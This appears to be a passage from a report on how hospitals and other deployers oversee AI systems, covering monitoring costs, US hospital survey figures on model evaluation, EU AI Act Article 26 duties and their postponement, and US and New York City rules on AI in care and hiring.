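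The limited evidence from outside health care suggests that agents will also strain organisations' software approval processes. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from German public bodies. Separate units for data protection, security and accessibility approved projects at set points, such as a launch or a new feature, and generally did not treat oversight as ongoing. Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents act too often and across too many departments for such approvals to work, so the departments that use them must do more of the oversight. But the officials described staff in those departments as overworked and lacking digital skills.

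### What monitoring costs

Published accounts rarely give the yearly cost of monitoring. Cook and colleagues report no budget or staff numbers for Mayo. Sendak and colleagues estimate that building and launching Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four people working for a year, not counting students and trainees. An earlier, simpler model had cost Duke an estimated $220,000. Wang and Wang found that studies of AI in hospital operations often describe the work that continues after launch but seldom report its cost.

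A study of the AI tool Hyperscribe, led by employees of its supplier, gives one of the few itemised breakdowns of cost. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours in total reviewing cases and writing scoring guides for 823 of them. Computing for the whole evaluation cost about $25,000. The paper's cost per guide implies a rate of about $100 an hour for clinicians, so their time was worth about $92,000, almost four times the cost of computing. The hospital or supplier can reuse the guides, and testing another version of the tool costs about $3,600. Even so, few small hospitals could spare 919 clinician hours for one tool.

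The Institute for Healthcare Improvement notes that some organisations give each model three owners: a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional. It adds that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, has raised a similar concern about the cost of AI as a whole, asking in an article published by Scientific American, "If it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable?"

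Small hospitals can still do part of this. One person could check every week that each tool is running, that its inputs have not suddenly gone blank and that its alert rate has not jumped, and a clinician could read 20 outputs a month. For five tools, this might take a few days a month, though that is a guess. It would catch failures like Mayo's zeros, the mammography upgrade and the scribe's template, as long as the supplier lets the hospital see the counts. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts targeted manual review where a department lacks the infrastructure for automated audits, and Kellogg and colleagues propose a "lite" version of their scheme for small organisations. Such checks would still probably miss a slow fall from 90% to 80% for a year or more.

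### Staff, experience and cases

The programmes at Mayo, Stanford and Duke fit prediction 1, that spare staff and usable data make oversight more likely. They are weak evidence, however, because hospitals that monitor badly rarely publish papers about it, and large academic centres have many other advantages. Mayo's history suggests that resources alone are not enough. It had engineers, data and a dedicated team from 2019, but for years it relied on radiologists to notice missing results. Its monitoring became systematic when the team wrote a plan for each algorithm.

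Given the detection arithmetic, "usable data" in prediction 1 has to include enough cases, which depends on how many patients a hospital treats. A small hospital with excellent records and a full-time analyst could monitor integrity as well as Mayo does, but would still need 14 months to notice a ten-point fall in sensitivity for a condition it sees five times a month.

Duke offers the best support for Prediction 2, on earlier experience. In 2018 its innovation institute (DIHI) had only four full-time staff, two interns, a doctoral student and five medical students, according to the institute's slides (DIHI, 2020). The infrastructure they helped build for Sepsis Watch later supported other models, and five of the 11 people who wrote the 2026 paper on Scout had also worked on the sepsis system. Stanford has a similar record. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes an in-house platform for running and monitoring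 models. Stanford researchers had tested it by running 12 models silently more than two years before Keyes and colleagues published their framework.

Experience can take years to have this effect. Mayo had used its first algorithm for more than four years before it monitored systematically. Experience may also transfer poorly to new kinds of system. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends training staff about language models, but its guidance does not cover how to monitor them. Duke had been running Sepsis Watch for over seven years when security reviewers spent three months in 2026 examining another tool, Scout, before its general release. They found that the institute still had to make Scout's audit logs independently verifiable.

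## Which hospitals say they monitor their AI?

Mayo, Stanford and Duke publish papers about their monitoring, but most hospitals do not. The best national data come from a yearly IT survey by the American Hospital Association, a trade body. ASTP, the federal health department's technology policy office, pays for the survey. The association added questions about predictive models in 2023.

The association writes to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's IT, usually the chief information officer, answer the questions. The published analyses cover non-federal acute care hospitals, so they leave out Veterans Affairs hospitals.

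| Survey | When | Hospitals that responded | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | March to August | 2,547 | 58% |
| 2024 | April to September | 2,253 | 51% |
| 2025 | April to October | 2,351 | 55% |

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* that the hospitals that did not respond were more often small, rural and independent. Researchers correct for this by giving extra weight to similar hospitals that did respond. The correction fails if the missing hospitals differ in ways nobody recorded. For example, a hospital where nobody keeps track of AI may be less likely to return a form about it.

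### Four-fifths, or a little over half

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in a federal brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The brief's definition of predictive AI includes conventional statistical scores as well as machine learning. Among hospitals in multi-hospital systems, 86% used such models, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

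Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% said they did some evaluation or monitoring after launch, but only 58% said they did so for all or most of their models. Another 20% did so for some or a few. Of the rest, 18% did not know and about 3% reported none.

The brief does not show whether monitoring is becoming more common, because its appendix gives monitoring figures only for 2024. According to the chart's notes, the 2023 questionnaire did not cover monitoring. A written description of the chart on ASTP's website mistakenly dates the monitoring figures to 2023.

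For every hospital that reported no monitoring, about six answered "don't know". Some of these respondents may not have been the person who is supposed to know the hospital's IT best, which would make the answer less surprising. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), the blank questionnaire for the following year, ends by asking whether the chief information officer has reviewed the answers.

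The question is also hard to answer because the association asked what share of a hospital's models had been evaluated. An officer who knows that radiology checks its tools but doesn't know what the billing department does cannot give a share. Other hospitals may not monitor their models at all.

Between 79% and 97% of users monitor at least one model, depending on how many of those that answered "don't know" do some monitoring. But a hospital whose chief information officer can't say whether its models are monitored has a problem even if some department is checking them carefully. IT staff will be slow to repair a broken connection if they don't know which models depend on it or who is monitoring them.

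### One survey, two sets of figures for 2023

Two sets of figures from the 2023 survey seem to contradict each other. In January 2025, Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning that a model works less well for some groups of patients. The federal brief gives 80% and 73% for the same year.

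The two analyses count different things. The federal figures include any hospital that had tested at least one model, while the lower figures almost match the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nong and colleagues | 61% | 44% |
| Huang and colleagues, all or most models | 63% | 45% |
| Chang and colleagues, all or most models | 63% | 44% |
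| Chang and colleagues, at least one model | 80% | 73% |

Nong and colleagues' own wording fits this explanation. In a passage quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025), they write that fewer than half of hospitals "systematically evaluated models for bias". Retellings often dropped the qualifier "systematically". Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025), a podcast interview with Nong, introduced the result by saying that only 61% of hospitals tested their tools for accuracy. Another 17% of users had tested some or a few of their models, so a listener would wrongly conclude that the other 39% had never tested any.

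Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share testing for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The share testing at least one model barely changed, so the increase apparently came from hospitals that already tested some models and began testing more. However, Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% to 17% over the same period. Both changes could be real, in different hospitals. But such a large jump suggests that the form or the people filling it in had changed, which could also have affected the answers about testing.

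### Systems, chains and everyone else

The appendix to ASTP's brief breaks the 2024 answers down by type of hospital. It does not label its monitoring percentages, but they match the share of users that monitor all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Of users, monitor all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% |
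| Rural | 56% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| Member of a system | 86% | 62% |
| Leading record vendor | 90% | 63% |
| Other record vendors | 50% | 49% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 81% |

Large hospitals report more monitoring than small ones, and Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins tested their models more often. Both findings fit prediction 1, on spare staff and usable data. But the gap between system members and independent hospitals is 24 percentage points, twice the 12-point gap between the largest and smallest hospitals. Belonging to a system seems to matter more than having many beds, although the appendix compares hospitals on one characteristic at a time, so its figures don't separate the two effects.

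A small hospital with no spare staff can still answer yes if it belongs to a health system, because the association asked about evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system". If the head office of a 20-hospital system tests a sepsis model once on pooled records, every hospital in the system can truthfully report an evaluation. Pooling supplies the confirmed cases that a small hospital lacks, but it could also hide a fault at one site, such as a changed laboratory code. Prediction 1 should therefore count the staff and data a hospital can borrow as well as its own, although the survey cannot show how much hospitals borrow.

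The high rate among for-profit hospitals probably has more to do with how the survey works than with for-profit ownership. In 2024, 83% of for-profit users said they tested all or most models for accuracy, 83% said they tested them for bias, and 81% said they monitored them. No other type of hospital gave such uniform answers. The share of for-profit users with self-developed models also fell from 83% to 43% in a single year. It seems more likely that a few large chains changed an answer that applied to all their sites than that dozens of hospitals separately abandoned their own models within 12 months. Chang and colleagues attribute some of the large swings in where hospitals got their models partly to decisions by whole hospital systems. If one head office answers for 100 hospitals, the survey counts its answer 100 times, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they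 are.

Customers of the leading record vendor also report more monitoring. The vendor may supply useful tools for checking models, or its customers may have more staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes another of Nong and colleagues' results, that local testing was more common in hospitals that built their own models than in those that used their record vendor's. The two results can both be true because many hospitals use both kinds of model. In 2024, 56% of the leading vendor's customers that used predictive AI had also developed models themselves, compared with 38% of other vendors' customers.

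Multiplying the table's two columns suggests that roughly 33% of all system hospitals use predictive AI without reporting that they monitor most of it, compared with 23% of independents. So system hospitals' higher monitoring rates do not mean that their patients encounter less unmonitored AI. The share is lower among independents because so many of them use no predictive AI. Nong told Tradeoffs that hospitals with few resources face a bad choice between using tools they cannot validate and going without tools that might help. Most independents appear to have gone without, at least with predictive models.

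Reported testing varies with what the model is used for as well as with the type of hospital. In 2023, hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risks were more likely to report local testing than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up, according to Fierce Healthcare. Use also grew fastest in billing, from 36% of users in 2023 to 61% in 2024, while scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. If a billing model wrongly refers patients to debt collectors, the error will not show up in a count of deaths or transfers, so the people who watch for clinical harm may never see it.

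Spare capacity probably explains only part of this. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists five reasons Nong and colleagues suggest for why hospitals skip thorough evaluation. Two of them, cost and a lack of technical skill, fit prediction 1. Hospitals may also underestimate the harm, have no financial incentive to evaluate, or think nobody requires it, and any of these could stop a rich hospital from checking its models.

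### Five bodies or one owner

In 2024 the association also asked who was accountable for evaluating models, and let hospitals tick more than one answer.

| Accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive models | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| A decision support committee or other general committee | 56% |
| A senior executive, such as the chief information officer | 55% |
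| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

74% of hospitals named more than one body, a quarter named four and 13% named all five. Chang and colleagues see a parallel with financial companies, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each have their own job in checking quantitative models. The association did not ask hospitals whether their committees, executives and department heads had divided the work or whether each assumed another was doing it.

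These answers hardly test Prediction 3, which is about a named owner with the power to stop a system. Being accountable for evaluating a model is different from being allowed to switch it off, so a hospital that ticked all five boxes may still have nobody with that power. The 23% of hospitals that named a single body look closest to having one owner, but that body could be a committee. The brief also does not compare monitoring between hospitals with one accountable body and those with several, although the survey data would allow it.

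Nong's earlier interviews at 13 academic medical centres show the range more clearly. She told Tradeoffs that some had a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool, while at others one person basically decided what to use. She prefers the committee, and for approving tools she is probably right, since one person can easily overlook bias or a conflict with existing work. Only four of the 13 described considering equity in their reviews. But when a faulty tool needs to be stopped, delay does more harm than a narrow point of view. A hospital could sensibly have a committee approve its models and give one person the power to suspend them.

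The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) calls for clearer governance because hospitals vary so much in how deeply they evaluate these tools. Its first recommendation is to set up multidisciplinary oversight early, which is good advice for a hospital with no process. But 58% of hospitals using predictive AI already name three or more accountable bodies, and adding another would not make it clearer who acts when a model fails.

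### Experience and the next technology

Under prediction 2, hospitals that have run models before should oversee the next one better. For most hospitals, the next one was generative AI, which produces new text such as draft notes. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the 2024 survey to identify which hospitals adopted it first.

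They counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) each hospital using predictive models applied to most or all of its models. Hospitals tended towards the extremes, with 47% applying all three checks, 33% applying none and only 21% applying one or two. The 33% includes hospitals that checked just some of their models, so it does not contradict the 3% that reported no monitoring at all.

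Hospitals with more experience of using predictive models were more likely to use generative AI. Of the hospitals with machine learning in their records, 53% already used generative AI there, compared with under 5% of those with no predictive models. The link between experience of checking models and adoption was less straightforward.

| Checks applied to most or all predictive models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year |
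|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% |
| One | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 40% | 40% |

Everson and colleagues then compared current users only with hospitals planning to start within a year, and adjusted for other characteristics. Hospitals that did all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to be current users than those that did one check. The researchers suggest that hospitals that evaluate more thoroughly are more cautious and wait for better evidence.

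The chains are another possible explanation. For-profit hospitals report all three checks at very high rates. In 2024, only 6.5% of them used generative AI in their records, while 51% planned to within a year. The analysis adjusts for ownership, which should remove much of this effect, but the adjustment works poorly if a few head offices account for most of the answers.

Even if some hospitals were cautious, the result concerns only when hospitals adopted generative AI. It cannot show whether experienced hospitals monitored generative AI better, because the 2024 survey's questions about evaluation covered only predictive models. The link between building models and testing them supports prediction 2 more strongly. Nong and colleagues attribute this link to the similar expertise that both tasks require. However, hospitals that build models also tend to be richer, and they depend less on suppliers.

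### Generative AI in 2025

By 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (October 2026). Richwine, Everson and Nong call this more than double the 2024 rate of 32%. The comparison exaggerates the growth because the 2024 figure covered only tools built into the electronic record, while the 2025 figure covers any tool. Use of built-in tools alone rose from 32% to 61%, which is still close to double. The most common use was the AI scribe, which 73% of hospitals had.

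Among the hospitals that used generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers, 61% had tools from their record vendor, and 29% had developed some themselves. Many hospitals therefore have at least one company besides their record vendor to ask when something goes wrong. Hospitals with any AI reported an average of nine uses from a list of 16, so monitoring "most models" now means keeping up with several quite different tools.

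Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were still less likely than others to use predictive AI after adjustment for other characteristics. Richwine and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for generative AI. Critical access hospitals were also among the least likely to report monitoring in 2024. Of those that used predictive AI, 47% said they monitored all or most of their models. If that has not changed, generative AI is spreading to many hospitals that do not yet monitor most of their simpler, predictive models.

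The association's 2025 survey asked hospitals what share of their generative AI tools they had evaluated for accuracy and bias and monitored after launch, separately from their predictive models. Richwine and colleagues report the results on adoption, uses and suppliers, but not on evaluation or monitoring. The latest evaluation and monitoring figures in any of these studies are therefore from 2024, and they do not cover generative AI.

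The American Hospital Association (2026) repeats the evaluation and accountability questions in its 2026 questionnaire and adds agentic AI, with a scheduling agent as its example. Another new question covers particular tools in routine use, including sepsis alerts and software that flags bleeding on head scans. Researchers could use those answers to compare hospitals that run the same kind of tool, which would help to separate a hospital's competence from how difficult its tools are to oversee.

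### What a "yes" can cover

None of the questionnaires defines monitoring. The 2024 wording was "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a single check a month after launch would count. In 2025 the association added "of accuracy, bias or impact", which is more specific about what to measure but doesn't set a frequency. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study in radiology, describes current practice as frequently manual, reactive and ad hoc, relying on methods such as informal user comments, occasional audits and incident reports. It warns that these methods may not detect new problems promptly. A hospital that used any of them could truthfully answer yes, as Mayo could have during the years when radiologists had to tell the AI team that results were missing.

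Some hospitals may also have overstated how much they evaluate their AI because they were excited about the technology or worried about bias, according to MedTech Dive's account of the *Health Affairs* study. Nobody has checked the answers against logs or committee minutes, so the direction of the error is a guess, but few chief information officers have a reason to understate how carefully they monitor their models.

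Changes to the survey form can also alter the results substantially. In 2024, 71% of hospitals reported predictive AI in their records, but in 2025 only 57% did. Part of the drop is because the 2024 figure leaves out hospitals that answered "don't know". Everson and colleagues included them, and their 2024 figures imply about 68%, which still leaves a fall of 11 points during a boom in AI. The most likely reason is that the 2025 form also asked about AI outside the record, and some respondents moved their models into that category. "Monitoring" is a vaguer term than "in your record", so the monitoring figures deserve at least as much caution.

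The evaluation figures also cover only hospitals that have adopted predictive AI. Among independent hospitals, 37% have done so, and they are probably better staffed than the rest. If the rest follow, the share of independent adopters that monitor most of their models could fall below 38% even if no hospital gets worse at monitoring.

Most importantly, the association asks only about the first step of the oversight loop. It would learn more by asking when each hospital last changed or switched off a model because of what its monitoring found than by collecting another year of adoption figures. A hospital that has run nine tools for three years without ever doing so has either been lucky or has not monitored them closely.

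For other countries, the evidence is mostly descriptive. *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches*, which compares how health systems promote AI, found that evaluation varied in depth and rigour and that national or regional coordination was limited. Catalonia was an exception, with a national evaluation service for the teams that deliver care. Evaluation there is meant to continue through a tool's life, including deciding how to intervene if performance changes. An independent American hospital has no similar service unless it joins a system. But the Catalan service is still at an early stage, and the case studies include no figures on how many faults it has caught.

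## What does the law require of deployers, and do they comply?

Nong and colleagues suggested that some hospitals skip thorough evaluation of their AI because they think nobody requires it. As of December 2026, those hospitals are mostly right. The most detailed duties on deployers are in Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, and they do not apply until December 2027. American rules already in force are narrower. One covers discrimination in health care, another covers federal agencies, and a New York City law covers hiring tools.

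### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 applies only to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines in two ways. The first definition covers products, or safety components of products, that need outside approval under the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I. A deterioration score sold in Europe would probably qualify as a medical device of this kind. The second covers systems put to a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit or education. Much of what hospitals now buy may fit neither definition. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that AI agents, for example, are not necessarily high-risk. A hospital whose scheduling agent is not high-risk has none of the duties below for that agent.

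*Article 26*, published in full on the European Commission's website, requires a deployer to take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the supplier's instructions. If bed managers started using a ward score to choose which patients could leave intensive care, the hospital would probably be in breach. To prevent this, the hospital would have to know what its staff use the score for, not just how often they open it.

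The deployer must also assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. On a literal reading, the invented hospital Northgate would have breached this requirement, because its analysts had the competence but a committee had the authority. The requirement is close to prediction 3, on a named owner with the power to stop the system. But the article does not specify what the authority must cover, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

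A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Millbrook, the other invented hospital, maintained its own connection to the laboratory, so it would probably have been legally responsible for the lost lactate results. Northgate's supplier ran the connection, so Northgate could argue that it did not control the data. A hospital that gives up control of its data feeds therefore also avoids this duty, although prediction 6 implies that it becomes worse at correcting faults.

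A single sentence in the law requires deployers to monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to pass information to the supplier, which has its own monitoring duty under Article 72. It does not specify how often to monitor or what to measure. If the instructions recommend checking only that the software is running, a hospital could follow them and never notice that the score had begun to miss patients. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the duty by following the internal governance rules they already have under financial services law.

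The duty to suspend is the strictest. If a deployer has reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the national authority without undue delay. Under this rule, Northgate could hardly have kept using its faulty score until a committee met. But the duty begins only when a deployer has reason for concern, which an organisation that never monitors its systems is unlikely to have.

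Deployers must also report any "serious incident" immediately, first to the supplier and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the definition depends mainly on harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, and leaves out near misses. If the deployer cannot reach the supplier, it must follow the supplier's reporting rules, which allow two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

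Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. A silent failure can last much longer than six months. The Brigham's thyroid alert had been faulty for more than three years before anybody noticed, and a hospital that kept logs only for the legal minimum would have deleted the relevant ones long before then.

The rest of the article is mostly about informing people. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers whose Annex III systems help make decisions about people must tell those people. Public authorities must check that a system is in the EU's register, and may not use it if it isn't.

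Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it covers public institutions, private bodies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for credit checks or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. This helps prepare the deployer for the later steps of the oversight loop. However, Article 27 covers only Annex III uses, so a hospital does not have to write an assessment for a score that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

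Article 4, on AI literacy, requires all deployers, whatever the risk of their systems, to take measures to help staff understand the AI they work with.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Article 26 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it days beforehand through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Deployers of Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and deployers of Annex I systems, which include medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The amendments also postponed Article 27 but did not change the wording of Article 26.

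The regulation cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons. The bodies responsible for writing the standards did miss deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, which covers quality management at suppliers, came out in October 2026.

Guidance for deployers is also unfinished. The European Commission promises further guidelines on deployers' obligations in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). It must also publish guidance on suppliers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin, but the accompanying template will be voluntary rather than binding, as lawmakers had originally planned. A deployer's monitoring depends on what its supplier recommends, so if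 suppliers choose very different plans, their customers will have very different duties.

The Omnibus also softened Article 4, which had required deployers to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Deployers must now "take measures to support" its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An earlier draft from the Council of the EU would have moved the main duty to governments and the Commission, but the final text keeps it on suppliers and deployers. Another amendment allows deployers, under strict safeguards, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias in a system, but states that they have no obligation to look for it.

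The change to Article 111 is the least noticed, but it may matter most for drift. Under the revised article, the high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's preamble, the relevant date is when the supplier sold the first unit of that type and model. A private hospital could therefore buy a deterioration score in 2029 and have none of the Article 26 duties if the supplier first sold the same version before August 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a particular public hospital may or may not count as a public authority.

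There is a reasonable case for this exemption, because without it suppliers would have to recertify products that hospitals already rely on. But it exempts systems that need oversight. Under Article 111, a model stays exempt as long as it isn't changed, and drift typically affects models that stay the same while the hospital around them changes. All four clinical models that Kopanitsa followed got worse, although nobody had altered them.

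Some duties do apply in December 2026. Besides Article 4, deployers must obey the Act's bans on certain uses. One of these, a ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December. Since August, deployers have also had to tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition and sorting by biometric features, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026). None of these duties would lead a hospital to discover that its deterioration score had stopped receiving lactate results.

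### American rules

In the United States, the rule that comes closest to governing hospitals' use of AI is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. This covers nearly every hospital. A 2024 regulation applied the prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as AI. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* explains that health providers must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use such tools. Since May 2025 they have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use traits such as race or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

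A federal court struck out the regulation's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. The other provisions remain in force, according to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), so the rule on decision support tools survives. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that the health department has stopped using disparate impact as a test under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. Harm from biased models usually takes this form, because hardly anyone deliberately builds a score that works badly for Black patients. Whether the change also weakens the rule on decision support tools is unsettled.

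Even at its strongest, the rule addresses only part of oversight. A changed laboratory code that hides every patient's lactate results, for example, is not discrimination. A model can also be biased without using race or age as an input, for instance if it relies on past spending and one group has had less access to care. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still cover such a model, but a hospital would not find it by carrying out its duty to search for risky inputs. There is no evidence yet on compliance with this duty. The hospital survey's latest published figures on bias testing are for 2024, the year before the duty began.

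Federal agencies have broader duties. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a 2024 version from the previous administration. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before launch, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the people who run it, arrange for human intervention, offer a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. They had a year to comply. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet these requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver.

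This list is closer to the oversight loop than Article 26 is, and its requirement for feedback matches prediction 5. But the White House can impose these requirements on agencies that lack the capacity to meet them. In January 2026, three months before the deadline, Veterans Affairs still had no formal way to track the risks of its chat tools. It is unclear whether those tools count as high-impact. If they don't, the memorandum's strictest requirements do not cover software that clinicians use with patients' records.

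Colorado passed the first broad state law on the subject in 2024. It covered AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Deployers would have had to run a risk management programme, assess each system every year and report any discrimination they found to the state's attorney general. These duties never took effect, because legislators first postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the yearly assessments, which might have made deployers look for faults themselves. It relies instead on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review on request, safeguards that depend on the affected person suspecting that something went wrong.

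### From duty to capacity

Each of these duties presumes that the deployer can do something in particular. The numbers in brackets refer to the six predictions.

| Duty | Step of the oversight loop | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|
| EU: follow the instructions | None directly; it prevents misuse | Knowledge of how staff really use the system (5) |
| EU: assign competent overseers with authority | Detect; decide | Spare staff and a named owner (1, 3) |
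| EU: ensure suitable input data | Detect | Control over data feeds (6) |
| EU: monitor operation | Detect | Staff, linked data and enough cases (1, 2) |
| EU: keep logs | Find the cause | Access to the logs and someone who can read them (2, 6) |
| EU: suspend use and report | Decide | Power to stop, and a way to work without the system (3) |
| US health care: identify risky tools | Detect | A complete list of tools and their inputs (1, 6) |
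| US health care: reduce the risk | Correct | Power to change or replace a tool (6) |
| US agencies: test, monitor and seek feedback | Detect | Staff, data and a reporting channel (1, 5) |
| US agencies: stop systems that fall short | Decide | Power to stop (3) |

The duties mostly concern detecting problems and deciding what to do about them. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs, which help only if somebody investigates, but it does not require them to find the cause of a fault. Under the Act, suppliers are mainly responsible for repair, since they must correct systems that do not meet the rules. This makes sense for a licensed product that a hospital cannot alter, but many faults start in the hospital's own codes, interfaces and routines, which the supplier may be unable to fix. Several proposals would divide these duties differently.

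Article 26 does not require deployers to check that a correction worked. A hospital that suspends its score under the article can switch it back on as soon as the supplier reports a repair. A report of a repair can be wrong, as when the head of the Veterans Affairs records programme declared the work on Spokane's queue complete while the queue still held hundreds of lost orders. The duty to monitor resumes with the system, and monitoring might eventually reveal a failed repair if the failure is obvious. But a small hospital could take more than a year to notice a moderate loss of accuracy, and in the meantime staff would believe that the score was fixed. Testing the score once on known cases before restarting it would take an afternoon.

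None of the duties depends on complexity, the subject of prediction 4. A hospital whose score is connected to six other systems has the same duty to monitor as one with a freestanding fracture detector, though monitoring the connected score is much harder. The Omnibus simplified paperwork for smaller suppliers, but a district hospital with one part-time analyst has the same Article 26 duties as a teaching hospital with four.

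Fines could still push deployers to comply. A company that breaches Article 26 could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. EU countries each decide how far such fines apply to their public bodies, which include many hospitals.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

New York City has the longest record of enforcing a duty on deployers of AI. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. This duty is simpler than those in Article 26, and anyone can check whether the results are on the employer's website.

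To check compliance, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in 20 had published an audit.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. It applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without an audit may use no such tool, may have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues named "null compliance".

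The published audits had suspiciously good results. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio for women is 0.76. Lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but it is at least as likely that employers with bad results decided the law did not apply to them and did not publish their audits.

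The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two in two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, three-quarters were misrouted. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

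New York's reliance on complaints was unlikely to work, because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. She cannot tell whether software ranked her below the cut-off or whether it ranks women lower in general. Doctors at the Brigham had the same difficulty with alerts that failed to appear. A complaints system suits faults that victims can see, but almost nobody outside the employer can see this one. Hospitals may do better because they already record what happens to patients, but a health regulator that relied on patients to complain about a risk score would probably have the same problem as New York.

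### 480 incidents

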